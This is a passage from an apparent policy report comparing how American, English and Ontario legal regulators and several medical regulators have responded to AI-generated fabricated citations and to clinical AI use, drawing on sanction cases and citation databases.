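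In a separate disciplinary case, the Cleveland Metropolitan Bar Association filed a complaint against Wilson with Ohio's Board of Professional Conduct in 2025. The board held a hearing in March 2026 and recommended a suspension. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended Wilson indefinitely on 24 November 2026, about 13 months after the federal penalty.

The complaint that led to this punishment covered five client matters, and the AI brief with its four fake cases was only one of them. In another, a couple who had hired Wilson over a roofing dispute won a $625,000 malpractice judgment. By the March hearing Wilson had paid none of the court-ordered penalties.

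Regulators can discipline lawyers for AI-fabricated citations before conduct rules mention AI. On 22 November 2023, five months after *Mata*, Colorado's presiding disciplinary judge approved a suspension of one year and one day for Zachariah Crabill. Crabill had to serve 90 days of it and could avoid the rest by completing a two-year probation. According to Vaquill, Crabill found out before a hearing that a motion cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT, told nobody, and then falsely blamed an intern. The judge applied the existing conduct rules, which Colorado's supreme court did not amend to mention AI for another two years.

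This system works quickly because, in litigation, an opponent has a reason to read each filing closely, somebody has signed it, and a judge with power to punish is already in charge of the case. But it works only on the people who file. Every penalty in Vaquill's tracker fell on lawyers, their firms or their clients, and none fell on a company whose tool had invented the citation.

### How many cases there are

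Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A decision normally qualifies if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so an entry may record a fine, a warning or only a judge's remark. Charlotin also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

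The database more than doubled in under nine months, from 982 cases in early March 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November. On 10 October, 1,492 of its 2,184 cases were American.

Other counts suggest that the American figures are about right for federal courts but less complete for state courts. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's database with the warnings that Lexis and Westlaw attach to affected opinions. Charlotin had about 720 federal cases, Lexis 673 and Westlaw 645. For state courts, the figures were about 340, 216 and 152. The state counts differ so much that all three sources have probably missed some cases.

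Vaquill counted the American entries involving lawyers in a 12 October copy of the database and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Its total of 587 includes one undated entry. A separate count in Langham (2026), *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, written for Maryland's bar association, supports these figures, with 208 lawyer cases for 2025 and 256 for 2026 up to 27 July. The table combines the two counts, using Vaquill's lawyer figures for 2023, 2024 and the final row.

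| Decisions from | All American entries | Involving lawyers | Lawyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 | 38% |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 40% |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 256 | 38% |
| All years, to 10 October 2026 | 1,492 | 587 | 39% |

People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%. No bar governs them, so ethics opinions don't apply and they have no licence to lose. A judge can still fine them or dismiss their case. A few entries concern neither lawyers nor people representing themselves. Langham's figures for 2025 and 2026 include eight in which a judge was responsible for the invented material.

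### Who the lawyers were

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked more closely at the lawyers. Pfefferkorn downloaded the database in October 2025 and kept the American cases involving lawyers or paralegals. Removing one duplicate and two cases that actually concerned self-represented people left 114. Pfefferkorn read the court orders, identified the lawyers and looked up the size of each firm.

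Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers, so 90% were small. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The fabrications came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%.

The sample can't show whether small firms are more careless than large ones. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file. Large firms may also have staff who catch false citations before filing.

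Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, and tools sold to lawyers appeared too. In Vaquill's larger count a year later, 117 of the 587 lawyer entries identified a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involved a product made for legal work. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such products, so a firm that bans ChatGPT but trusts its legal research service is still at risk.

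### Bigger penalties at the top

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, produced the largest American penalty in the database. Joanne Couvrette was suing two brothers for $12 million and control of the family winery. Stephen Brigandi, a San Diego lawyer, represented her with help from a local lawyer, Tim Murphy. Three of their briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, after the fabrications were discovered, Brigandi removed the false material and refiled the argument, which Judge Mark Clarke called an attempted cover-up.

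In December 2025 Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500, following a scale that Oregon's court of appeals had recently devised. The fine was $500 for each of 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each of 8 fake quotations. In March 2026 Clarke set the other side's legal costs at $94,704.38. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that Murphy had to pay 15% of these costs for failing to take a meaningful part in the case. The fine and costs totaled $110,204.38, about 86% of which was compensation for the opponents.

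Clarke also dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently. The defendants had argued that Couvrette probably used the AI tool personally, and Couvrette's side offered no evidence against this. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) adds that Clarke had a copy of the decision sent to the Oregon State Bar.

In June 2026, in *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took away two immigration lawyers' right to appear before it. The opening brief in an asylum case had cited two nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. Law graduates without licences had written the arguments, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. The government's lawyers did not point out the fakes. Mike Sethi, whose name was on the brief, called the two nonexistent cases typographical errors and proposed real cases with similar names, but those did not support the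 argument. At the hearing, Sethi's colleague William Rounds told the judges three times that AI had not been used, then conceded that it was possible.

The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both for six months, although their clients had already won the appeal. For two years, the firm must also certify in its filings whether it used AI.

Federal courts admit lawyers to their own bars, so the Ninth Circuit could suspend Sethi and Rounds from practising before it but could not suspend their California licences. However, the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, must immediately suspend a lawyer once it receives a certified copy of a federal court's suspension order, and it suspended Sethi on that basis on 1 July.

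Sethi asked the board to lift the suspension and require checks on future filings instead, arguing that clients would suffer. Writing for the board in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*, Mullane (2026) refused and set the suspension at six months, starting the same day as the Ninth Circuit's. Sethi was now barred from the immigration courts as well, which was serious because Sethi's firm mainly handles immigration cases. On 1 October the board made the decision a precedent.

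A California State Bar judge refused to send a lawyer accused of citing nonexistent cases to the state's alternative discipline programme, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*. The programme is meant for lawyers whose misconduct is linked to addiction or mental illness. The lawyer had given no grounds for admission, and the judge doubted that any could exist. Given the programme's purpose, the refusal is little indication of how severe the eventual penalty will be.

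These cases are unusual. Vaquill counted 587 entries for American lawyers, of which 158 included a payment of more than $1. The median of those payments was $3,000. Another field marks 116 of the 587 entries as leading to a professional sanction, but it does not show how many of those lawyers lost their licence, even temporarily.

Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 59 to 21. These figures suggest the opposite of Langham's interpretation that judges have run out of patience. Part of the drop must be due to delay. For example, a version of Charlotin's list from before June 2026 records only an order for Sethi and Rounds to explain themselves, with no penalty. Even so, the severe rulings that made the news in 2026 do not show that the average lawyer who filed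 a fake citation was treated more harshly than before.

Courts still differ a good deal in how severely they respond. The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in March 2026 for more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. In the Seventh Circuit, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the majority told a lawyer to take more care, while a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations in one brief and wanted sanctions.

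### Paying for the error and paying for the lie

Judges say repeatedly that they punish dishonesty more than the use of AI. The Ninth Circuit wrote that it was not sanctioning Sethi and Rounds for using AI, and that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The law firm Steptoe quotes the court's remark that there is "no upside" to denying AI use.

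The two lawyers' penalties support this. Sethi had filed the false brief and then misdescribed it. Rounds's name was not on the brief, and his main fault was what he told the judges about it. Both received the same fine and suspension.

Two cases from Oregon's federal court show a similar contrast. Brigandi tried to hide 23 fabrications and was punished. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had filed two fake AI-generated citations promptly admitted it and took steps to correct the error, and NWSidebar reports that the court was satisfied. But the firm had filed far fewer fabrications, so candour may not explain the whole difference in outcome.

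In *After the Hallucination* (2026), Adam Feldman tried to separate the effect of the error's importance from that of the lawyer's response across more cases. He reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved American matters in the database that involved lawyers, with a stricter sample for cases where AI clearly played a part and the lawyer's response was on record. Nearly every error that mattered greatly to the case led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the mistake, and much rarer when they admitted it at once. This fits what the judges write. But lawyers with the worst errors have the most reason to conceal them, which would make lying appear to increase the punishment more than it does.

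In nine of the 19 matters in Vaquill's tracker, by a rough count based on the tracker's descriptions, the court criticised the lawyer for a false, evasive or unconvincing account. The nine include *Mata*, Crabill's suspension and *Couvrette*.

Honesty seems to reduce the penalty for a fabricated citation, but some honest lawyers have still been punished heavily. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer promptly admitted that a legal research tool had drafted both briefs. The Sixth Circuit gave him credit for the admission, but it still denied him all payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and forwarded its opinion for possible discipline. A federal judge in Mississippi barred two lawyers on opposite sides of the same case from the district for two years, mainly because neither had checked what their AI tools produced.

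### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

Several judges think the early penalties were too weak. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough, and disqualified three lawyers from a case. The Sixth Circuit wrote in 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Langham also takes the rising numbers as proof that lawyers ignored the warning in *Mata*.

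The numbers alone cannot prove this. Four things multiply together to produce the yearly count:

*decisions = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those containing an uncaught fabrication × share of those that a court notices and writes about*

Penalties are meant to lower the risk that any one AI-assisted brief contains a fake citation. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers file 10,000 such briefs in one year and 1 in 1,000 leads to a decision about a fake citation, for a total of 10 decisions. If lawyers file 200,000 the next year but are twice as careful, so that the rate falls to 1 in 2,000, there will be 100 decisions, ten times as many, even though the risk in each brief has halved.

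Detection has also changed. Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025 and had to find older ones in retrospect, so the jump from 14 lawyer cases in 2024 to 207 in 2025 may be partly due to when collection began. Opponents now have a financial incentive to look for fabricated citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

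In 2026 the number of cases seemed to start falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. This does not prove that deterrence has begun to work. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models, and the counts for the latest quarters will rise as more decisions come to light.

The entries for American lawyers show little sign of a decline. Their 2026 entries grew by 256 in the 208 days to 27 July and by 105 in the next 75 days, a slightly faster pace, though some of the later additions were probably older decisions.

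Fewer invented cases may also mean the errors are becoming harder to spot. The Ninth Circuit warned that newer models fabricate less but still often cite real cases for claims the cases don't support, and that finding such an error can require a close reading of the source. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's similar observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. A judge can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but checking what a real one stands for takes much longer, so more of these errors will go unnoticed.

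Comparing lawyers with self-represented people tests the effect of professional regulation better than the totals do. Self-represented people can use the same general-purpose models and appear before the same judges, but they face no professional discipline and have little reason to read ethics opinions. If guidance and discipline had made lawyers much more careful, lawyers' share of the American cases should have fallen, but it was 38% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026. The comparison would mislead if lawyers had taken up AI much faster than self-represented people, because their increased use could offset any increase in care. Still, it is evidence against a large deterrent effect from professional regulation in particular.

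Sanctions did not deter some lawyers from offending again. One of the lawyers in *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado case, was fined in July 2025 for a filing with nearly 30 defective citations, and again in May 2026 for misattributing a decision. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case. One of them had four cases in 30 days, too short a time for the first penalty to have had a deterrent effect.

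Fabricated citations are still uncommon. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, a ratio of about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and its comparison makes AI look more reliable than it is, because most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI-drafted brief and many fakes go unreported. Charlotin, who has read more of these decisions than almost anyone, also told Robert that there are not that many, all things considered.

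A better estimate would require checking every citation in a sample of ordinary filings, whether or not anyone had complained. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a more modest proposal by Oliver Roberts that courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office. This would give a fuller count of the lawyers who were punished, but it would still miss those who were never caught.

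## Lawyers in England and Ontario

Lawyers outside the United States have filed fabricated citations too. Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the United Kingdom by September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026). England and Ontario are worth comparing because lawyers in both places owe the courts much the same duties, but lawyers elect most of the people who run Ontario's regulator and none of those who run England's regulators. If professions tend to protect their own members, we would expect the English regulators to act sooner or punish more harshly than Ontario's.

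### Who runs the regulator

England has two main kinds of lawyer. Solicitors advise clients and prepare cases, and barristers mostly argue them in court. The Law Society used to both represent and regulate solicitors, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers. The Legal Services Act 2007 required them to separate the two roles. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) now regulates solicitors, and the Bar Standards Board (BSB) regulates barristers. The Legal Services Board oversees both regulators, and its chair and most of its members must be non-lawyers.

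The separation has limits. Solicitors' fees help fund the SRA. To strike a solicitor off, the SRA has to bring a case before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, whose three-member panels normally include two solicitors.

The Law Society of Ontario admits lawyers, writes their conduct rules and investigates complaints. Most members of its board are lawyers elected by their peers, and the provincial government appoints a minority of lay members. A separate voluntary association represents Ontario's lawyers, as the American Bar Association does for lawyers in the United States. Discipline cases go to the Law Society Tribunal, which is part of the law society but decides cases independently.

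### Guidance and duties

| Date | Issuer | Document | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Bar Standards Board | Blog post on *Mata v. Avianca* | No |
| 20 November 2023 | SRA | Report on the risks of AI | No |
| December 2023 | English judiciary | Guidance for judges | No |
| January 2024 | Bar Council | Guidance on ChatGPT and similar tools | No |
| April 2024 | Law Society of Ontario | White paper on generative AI | No |
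| December 2024 | Ontario's civil courts | Rule that lawyers certify the authorities they cite | Yes |
| By November 2025 | Upper Tribunal (immigration cases) | Signed statement that cited authorities exist | Yes |
| February 2026 | SRA | Compliance tips on AI | No |
| 17 August 2026 | SRA | Warning notice on misuse of AI | No, but the SRA takes it into account |

The BSB's post came 312 days after ChatGPT's release. The SRA's report came after 355 days, four more than California's guidance, and Ontario's white paper came after about 17 months. Both English regulators published before Ontario's did, but a blog post and a general report on risk are easier to produce than the white paper. It goes through the conduct rules on matters such as confidentiality, supervision and fees, much as an American ethics opinion does.

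The binding duties in both places are older than generative AI, but they differ on whether a lawyer must have known that a citation was false. A solicitor in England must not mislead the court, and the SRA can prove a breach without showing such knowledge. Ontario's equivalent rule forbids *knowingly* attempting to deceive a tribunal, according to *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence* (Thiele, 2026). An Ontario lawyer who files an invented case by mistake has therefore failed to act competently, but a charge of deception requires something more, such as a lie about where the case came from.

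### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which two High Court judges issued on 6 June 2025. They ruled on two sets of false citations under the court's inherent power to enforce lawyers' duties.

Frederick Ayinde had sued a London council for temporary housing. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, wrote the legal argument, which cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that the council had to house Ayinde while it reviewed his case, although the statute only allows it to. The council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases. A month later the law centre representing Ayinde sent a reply, which Forey had drafted, calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and declining to explain them.

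Forey then told a judge that she had taken one of the citations from her own list of cases, and the judge understood her to say that she kept photocopies in a box. He rejected this account because the case didn't exist and so couldn't have been photocopied, and he ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Forey has always denied knowingly using AI. The High Court thought that she had either deliberately invented the cases or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement, and that either would be contempt of court.

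In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun sought £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. His side cited 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on it without checking it. One of the fake decisions bore the name of the judge handling the application.

The High Court set out what judges can do in such cases:

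- Public criticism is the mildest response, and will rarely be enough by itself.
- The court can make the lawyer pay costs, or strike out the case.
- It can refer the lawyer to a regulator, which will usually be appropriate when someone has filed false citations.
- Contempt carries up to two years in prison, but carelessness isn't enough. The lawyer must have known that the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true.
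- In the worst cases the court can call in the police. Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life, and a barrister once served a prison sentence over a fake authority that had nothing to do with AI.

The choice depends partly on whether the lawyer gives a prompt, full and truthful explanation, a factor that American judges also stress.

Although the judges found enough evidence to begin contempt proceedings against Forey, they chose not to. She was very junior, a judge had already criticised her publicly, and they could not use contempt proceedings against her alone to examine the people who had trained and supervised her. They added that their decision was not a precedent. They referred Forey to the BSB, and referred Hussain and the law centre's chief executive, Victor Amadigwe, to the SRA. They cleared the paralegal who had sent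 the law centre's reply.

The judges found "no shortage of professional guidance" on AI, but concluded that "guidance on its own is insufficient to address the misuse of artificial intelligence". They called on regulators and the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether those leaders had done so.

That conclusion seems right, though the two cases are odd evidence for it. Forey said she already knew AI was unreliable, and Hussain's mistake was trusting his client's research. Better advice about chatbots might not have helped either of them, because both neglected the much older duty to look up a case before citing it.

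### The Upper Tribunal's response

The problem continued after the judgment. In August 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, referred a barrister to the BSB over a fake case from ChatGPT. Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT* reports that he had also failed to admit using it. The tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a decision dated 17 November 2025 that covers two cases, describes a "considerable increase" in fictitious authorities.

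In one case, a firm challenged the government's refusal to let Fiza Munir, a Pakistani graduate, stay in the country. The judge could not find four of the authorities the firm cited. The solicitor responsible, Zubair Rasheed, blamed a part-time trainee, who was his brother. Rasheed offered to show the judges a spreadsheet recording who had worked on each case, but Munir's wasn't on it. He told them the firm had deleted the entry in March, three months before it filed the claim.

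The tribunal referred Rasheed to the SRA. It considered that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses their own, because the supervisor has also failed to train the junior.

The other case concerned Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser who had cited one nonexistent decision and thought it might have come from Google's AI search. The judges tested the search themselves and, by rewording the same question, got it to name several different panels of judges for a case that nobody had decided. They have no authority over Google's product, so they told lawyers to check what it produces. Mohammed pointed out that his regulator, the Immigration Advice Authority, had issued no guidance on AI. The tribunal held him to the standard in *Ayinde* anyway, and made no referral only because he had already reported himself.

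The tribunal also changed its form for judicial review claims. The lawyer must now confirm that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the point. The third requirement goes beyond Florida's citation rule by covering real cases cited for points they don't support. The new form was in use within 164 days of *Ayinde*. The SRA took 437 days to issue its formal warning notice, though it had published its compliance tips in between.

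### What happened to the referred lawyers

The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and the Law Gazette reports that some investigations are still open. Large firms are affected too. Pinsent Masons, an international firm, reported itself over misleading letters to a court, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*.

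No disciplinary decision about Forey appears to be public. The first person to contest an AI case before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal was Abhishek Kumar, a foreign-qualified lawyer on the SRA's register, who was not among the solicitors judges referred in *Ayinde* and *Munir*. The tribunal heard his case on 29 July 2026, 418 days after *Ayinde*. The SRA may have dealt with some of the referred solicitors privately or through its own lesser penalties.

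The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) recounts that the SRA was prosecuting Kumar over a criminal conviction for employing a client who had no right to work in Britain. Kumar represented himself, and on 12 March 2026 he filed a defence containing wrong citations and misleading accounts of real cases. In an email on 9 April, he admitted that he had used AI to write the defence. The email contained new errors because he had used AI to write it too.

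The SRA added these documents to the charges. Kumar argued that he had thought *Ayinde* applied only to solicitors, and that he wasn't practising at the time. The tribunal rejected these arguments and struck him off. It did not need to find him dishonest, and gave most weight to the fact that he had repeated the errors after the SRA pointed them out. The hearing took place 139 days after he filed the defence. That is very quick, but the SRA was already his opponent in a pending case and did not have to wait for a complaint.

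### The Ontario suspension

*Toronto judge accuses lawyer of using AI and fake cases* (Brean, 2025) reports that Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer who practised alone, signed a written court argument dated 25 April 2025 that linked to four cases. Three did not exist, and in the fourth the court had decided the opposite of what Lee claimed. At the hearing on 1 May, Justice Frederick Myers asked whether she had used ChatGPT, and she said no.

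Ontario's rules already required lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite are authentic, as McCarthy Tétrault notes. Myers ordered Lee to explain why he should not hold her in contempt. Lee replied that a student had prepared the document with ChatGPT without her knowledge. She apologised and promised to take further training, and Myers accepted the apology.

The law society discovered that this was untrue. Its investigator asked who the student was, and Lee refused to answer until the investigator reminded her that she was legally required to. She then admitted that she had written the document herself. She hadn't employed a law student since the summer of 2024. Lee also confessed to Myers, who referred the contempt case to Ontario's attorney general.

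On 16 July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended Lee for six months and ordered her to pay the law society C$10,000. The penalty came 447 days after the date on the document. Mach (2026) reports in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license* that this may be the first time a Canadian regulator has suspended a lawyer partly over AI.

Law Times' *‘Out of character’* reports that the tribunal was "concerned" by Lee's reckless use of ChatGPT but "extremely troubled" by her later lies to the court and the law society. In her favour, it noted that she had a clean record over 30 years and had kept working for a client in need after legal aid stopped paying. Lee and the law society had jointly proposed the six-month suspension, which Thiele describes as generally the longest the law society imposes short of disbarment.

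### Did independence make a difference?

On speed, there is little sign that it did. England's regulators published guidance several months earlier than Ontario's. But by the time Ontario suspended Lee, 441 days after a judge first questioned her, England's tribunal had not heard any contested AI case. Lee's admissions and the agreed penalty shortened Ontario's process, while her earlier lies probably lengthened it.

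Severity is harder to compare. Striking off is a much heavier penalty than six months' suspension, but Kumar also had a criminal conviction, and the tribunal's summary gives striking off as the outcome for both that charge and his use of AI. A closer match is Shahryar Mazaheri, an Ontario lawyer who also represented himself before his own profession's tribunal and filed AI-fabricated citations. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* reports that the tribunal made him pay the law society's costs. Ontario looks milder here because costs are not discipline, but Mazaheri's licence was already suspended, and he was trying to have it restored when he filed the citations.

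One or two penalties in each place are too few to tell whether any difference between them reflects independence, the facts of each case, or something else, such as England's broader rule against misleading a court. Independence may also affect punishment less than the structure suggests, because solicitors normally hold two of the three seats on the English panel that decides whether to strike someone off.

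Ontario's handling of Lee counts against the idea that a regulator run by elected lawyers will protect a colleague. Myers had accepted her story, but the law society kept asking about it until it collapsed. Letting her off quietly would have been difficult, though, because the *National Post* had reported the fake cases two weeks after the date on her document, before the law society told her it was investigating.

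## Doctors' regulators in the United States, Britain and Australia

Medical bodies responded to generative AI about as quickly as bar associations did, and also applied duties their members already had. The AMA announced its AI principles on 28 November 2023, according to TechTarget's *AMA Publishes Guidance on AI Development, Deployment, Use* (2023), 12 days after California's bar published its guidance for lawyers. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license American doctors, released a report in May 2024. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) had published guidance by August 2024.

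Medicine had a head start, though. The AMA adopted its first AI policy in 2018. The FSMB held a symposium on AI in November 2019 and then set up a taskforce, which concluded that AI was a tool and that guidance should begin with the responsibilities of doctors who choose to use it. The FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) follows that conclusion, so some of the thinking behind it predates ChatGPT.

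### Who has to follow the guidance

The AMA's principles do not bind doctors. The AMA described them as a guide for its own dealings with the administration, Congress and industry, and much of their content concerns what those bodies should do. A year later its delegates adopted a longer policy, printed in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* ("augmented intelligence" is the AMA's term for AI). It gives doctors more advice, but the AMA still cannot take away a doctor's licence.

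FSMB is closer to that power. Its recommendations don't bind state boards, but delegates from all 70 boards adopted the report, according to FSMB (2024). Amy Joseph and Jeremy Sherer, lawyers at Orrick, point out on JD Supra that nine boards had members on the drafting committee, which makes the report a good indication of how boards will judge a doctor's use of AI.

In Britain and Australia the guidance comes from the regulators themselves. Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) licenses the country's doctors and sets binding standards for them. Its page *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* answers questions about how those standards apply to new technology. The GMC lists the page under *Learning materials*, alongside flowcharts and case studies, so the page illustrates the standards rather than adding to them.

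Ahpra works with national boards that register doctors, nurses and other practitioners. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) explains that the AI principles "translate existing obligations in practitioner codes of conduct". The binding obligations are those in the codes.

| Date | Document | Days since ChatGPT's release | Force |
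|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | AMA principles | 363 | Guide the AMA's lobbying |
| 2 May 2024 | FSMB report | 519 | Recommends practices to state boards |
| 22 August 2024 | Ahpra guidance | 631 | Explains binding codes of conduct |
| 12 November 2024 | AMA policy | 713 | States the AMA's position |
| Undated | GMC online resource | Unknown | Illustrates binding standards |

### Where the guidance agrees

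The GMC's page refers doctors to its general standards. The other three bodies give enough detail to compare. The Australian column below comes from Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*.

| Question | AMA policy | FSMB report | Ahpra guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the decision? | A qualified doctor must be able to intervene | The doctor, who must be able to justify following or rejecting the AI | The practitioner, even when the medical device regulator has approved the tool |
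| Must the doctor tell the patient? | Yes, when AI affects medical decisions or access to care | Yes, including when and how the doctor uses it | Yes, in detail that depends on the use |
| Does AI note-taking need the patient's consent? | Treats disclosure and consent as separate | Yes, as for any AI tool used in the patient's care | Yes, informed consent |
| Who checks AI-written notes? | The doctor, in a final review | The doctor | The practitioner, for accuracy and relevance |
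| What training do users need? | Practices should teach staff the risks of generative AI | Regular accredited courses | At a minimum, read the product information |

All three regulators expect a human to make the final decision and check what the AI writes. The duty to check notes is specific enough to follow, because a doctor can compare a draft with what happened in the consultation, but the duty to use human judgment is much vaguer.

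In a scenario from a British workshop, a hospital's AI marks an area of a CT scan as a tumour but cannot explain why. The area looks clear to the radiographer, but the AI may be able to detect changes before a person can. The patient wants treatment, which could have side effects. Under the FSMB's report, a doctor on the team should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its result and explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. Ahpra would tell the team to apply human judgment. Neither answer helps much, because the radiographer has already found nothing and the AI is useful only if it sometimes detects what people miss.

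Other medical bodies agree in similarly general terms. The American College of Physicians (ACP), an association for specialists in internal medicine, holds that AI should "complement, not replace" doctors' decisions, according to ACP's *Quick Look*. This principle is so general that a hospital that rarely followed its AI's advice and one that nearly always did could both claim to comply.

FSMB deliberately kept its report general. It argued that boards could not write rules for particular uses of AI fast enough to keep up with the technology, and it warned them against regulating things outside their authority. This generality has kept the report usable as tools have changed, but it left the harder work to individual boards, which FSMB asked to write clear guidelines on telling patients about AI.

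### Where it differs

The regulators disagree most clearly about consent. In Australia, a doctor needs the patient's informed consent to use an AI scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and should ideally write the patient's answer in the record. Ahpra warns that recording a private conversation without consent may have criminal implications. FSMB asks doctors to get consent before using any AI tool in a patient's care, partly because the tool may take in the patient's data.

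The AMA's policy calls for doctors to document the use of an AI scribe in the medical record, but their duty to tell the patient depends on whether the tool affects medical decisions or access to care. The AMA distinguishes this disclosure from informed consent, which it thinks can bring paperwork, legal language and delay. Some commenters on an earlier draft objected even to disclosure, arguing that it would burden hospitals and could damage patients' relationships with their doctors. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* takes a middle position and asks for consent "in some specific situations".

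American bars showed a similar pattern. Committees in both professions easily agreed that members must check their work, such as the citations in a lawyer's filing, but found it much harder to agree on what patients or clients should know about how members produced it.

The bodies also disagree about who should be held responsible for harm. FSMB wrote that the doctor "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The AMA promised to campaign for limits on doctors' liability. Its older policy would make developers of autonomous clinical AI accept liability for the system's failures and carry insurance. The AMA also supported a federal ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but strongly opposed making doctors liable for such discrimination.

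The two organisations differ as one would expect, since one is made up of licensing bodies and the other represents doctors. The AMA's position serves its members, but it may still be right, because a developer usually knows far more about a system's weaknesses than the doctor using it. The AMA also rejects self-regulation for AI in healthcare. It complained that the federal government had largely relied on promises from large AI developers, and its policy calls for national rules because "voluntary compliance is not sufficient".

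### What British regulators had not settled

More than three years after ChatGPT's release, British health regulators were still unsure about several of these questions. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees the GMC and the nine other bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. It commissioned a workshop on 27 February 2026. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) described the workshop that April. Participants included 17 service users and 16 people from regulators. Professionals who use AI were absent because a government commission was consulting them separately, so the report is better evidence of regulators' doubts than of doctors'.

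Some attendees thought that existing ethical principles covered AI, though professionals might need help applying them. Attendees found it hard to say how detailed that help should be, partly because "AI" includes everything from a booking chatbot to a system that reads scans. One attendee warned that guidance for all of it risked "genericising it to the point it stops saying anything".

Attendees also disagreed about consent. Some wanted it to be part of the shared decision between doctor and patient. Others thought patients should know about AI and have a choice without giving explicit consent each time, or that consent would no longer be an issue once AI became part of usual care. Several doubted that patients could understand an AI system well enough to give informed consent.

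The hardest question was who should be held responsible for harm. In one of the workshop's scenarios, Maya, a patient with darker skin, sends her GP practice a photograph of a new patch on her arm. An AI tool rates it as low concern, and a clinician looks at the image and agrees. The patch turns out to be an early melanoma. An audit then finds that the tool had been trained mostly on images of lighter skin.

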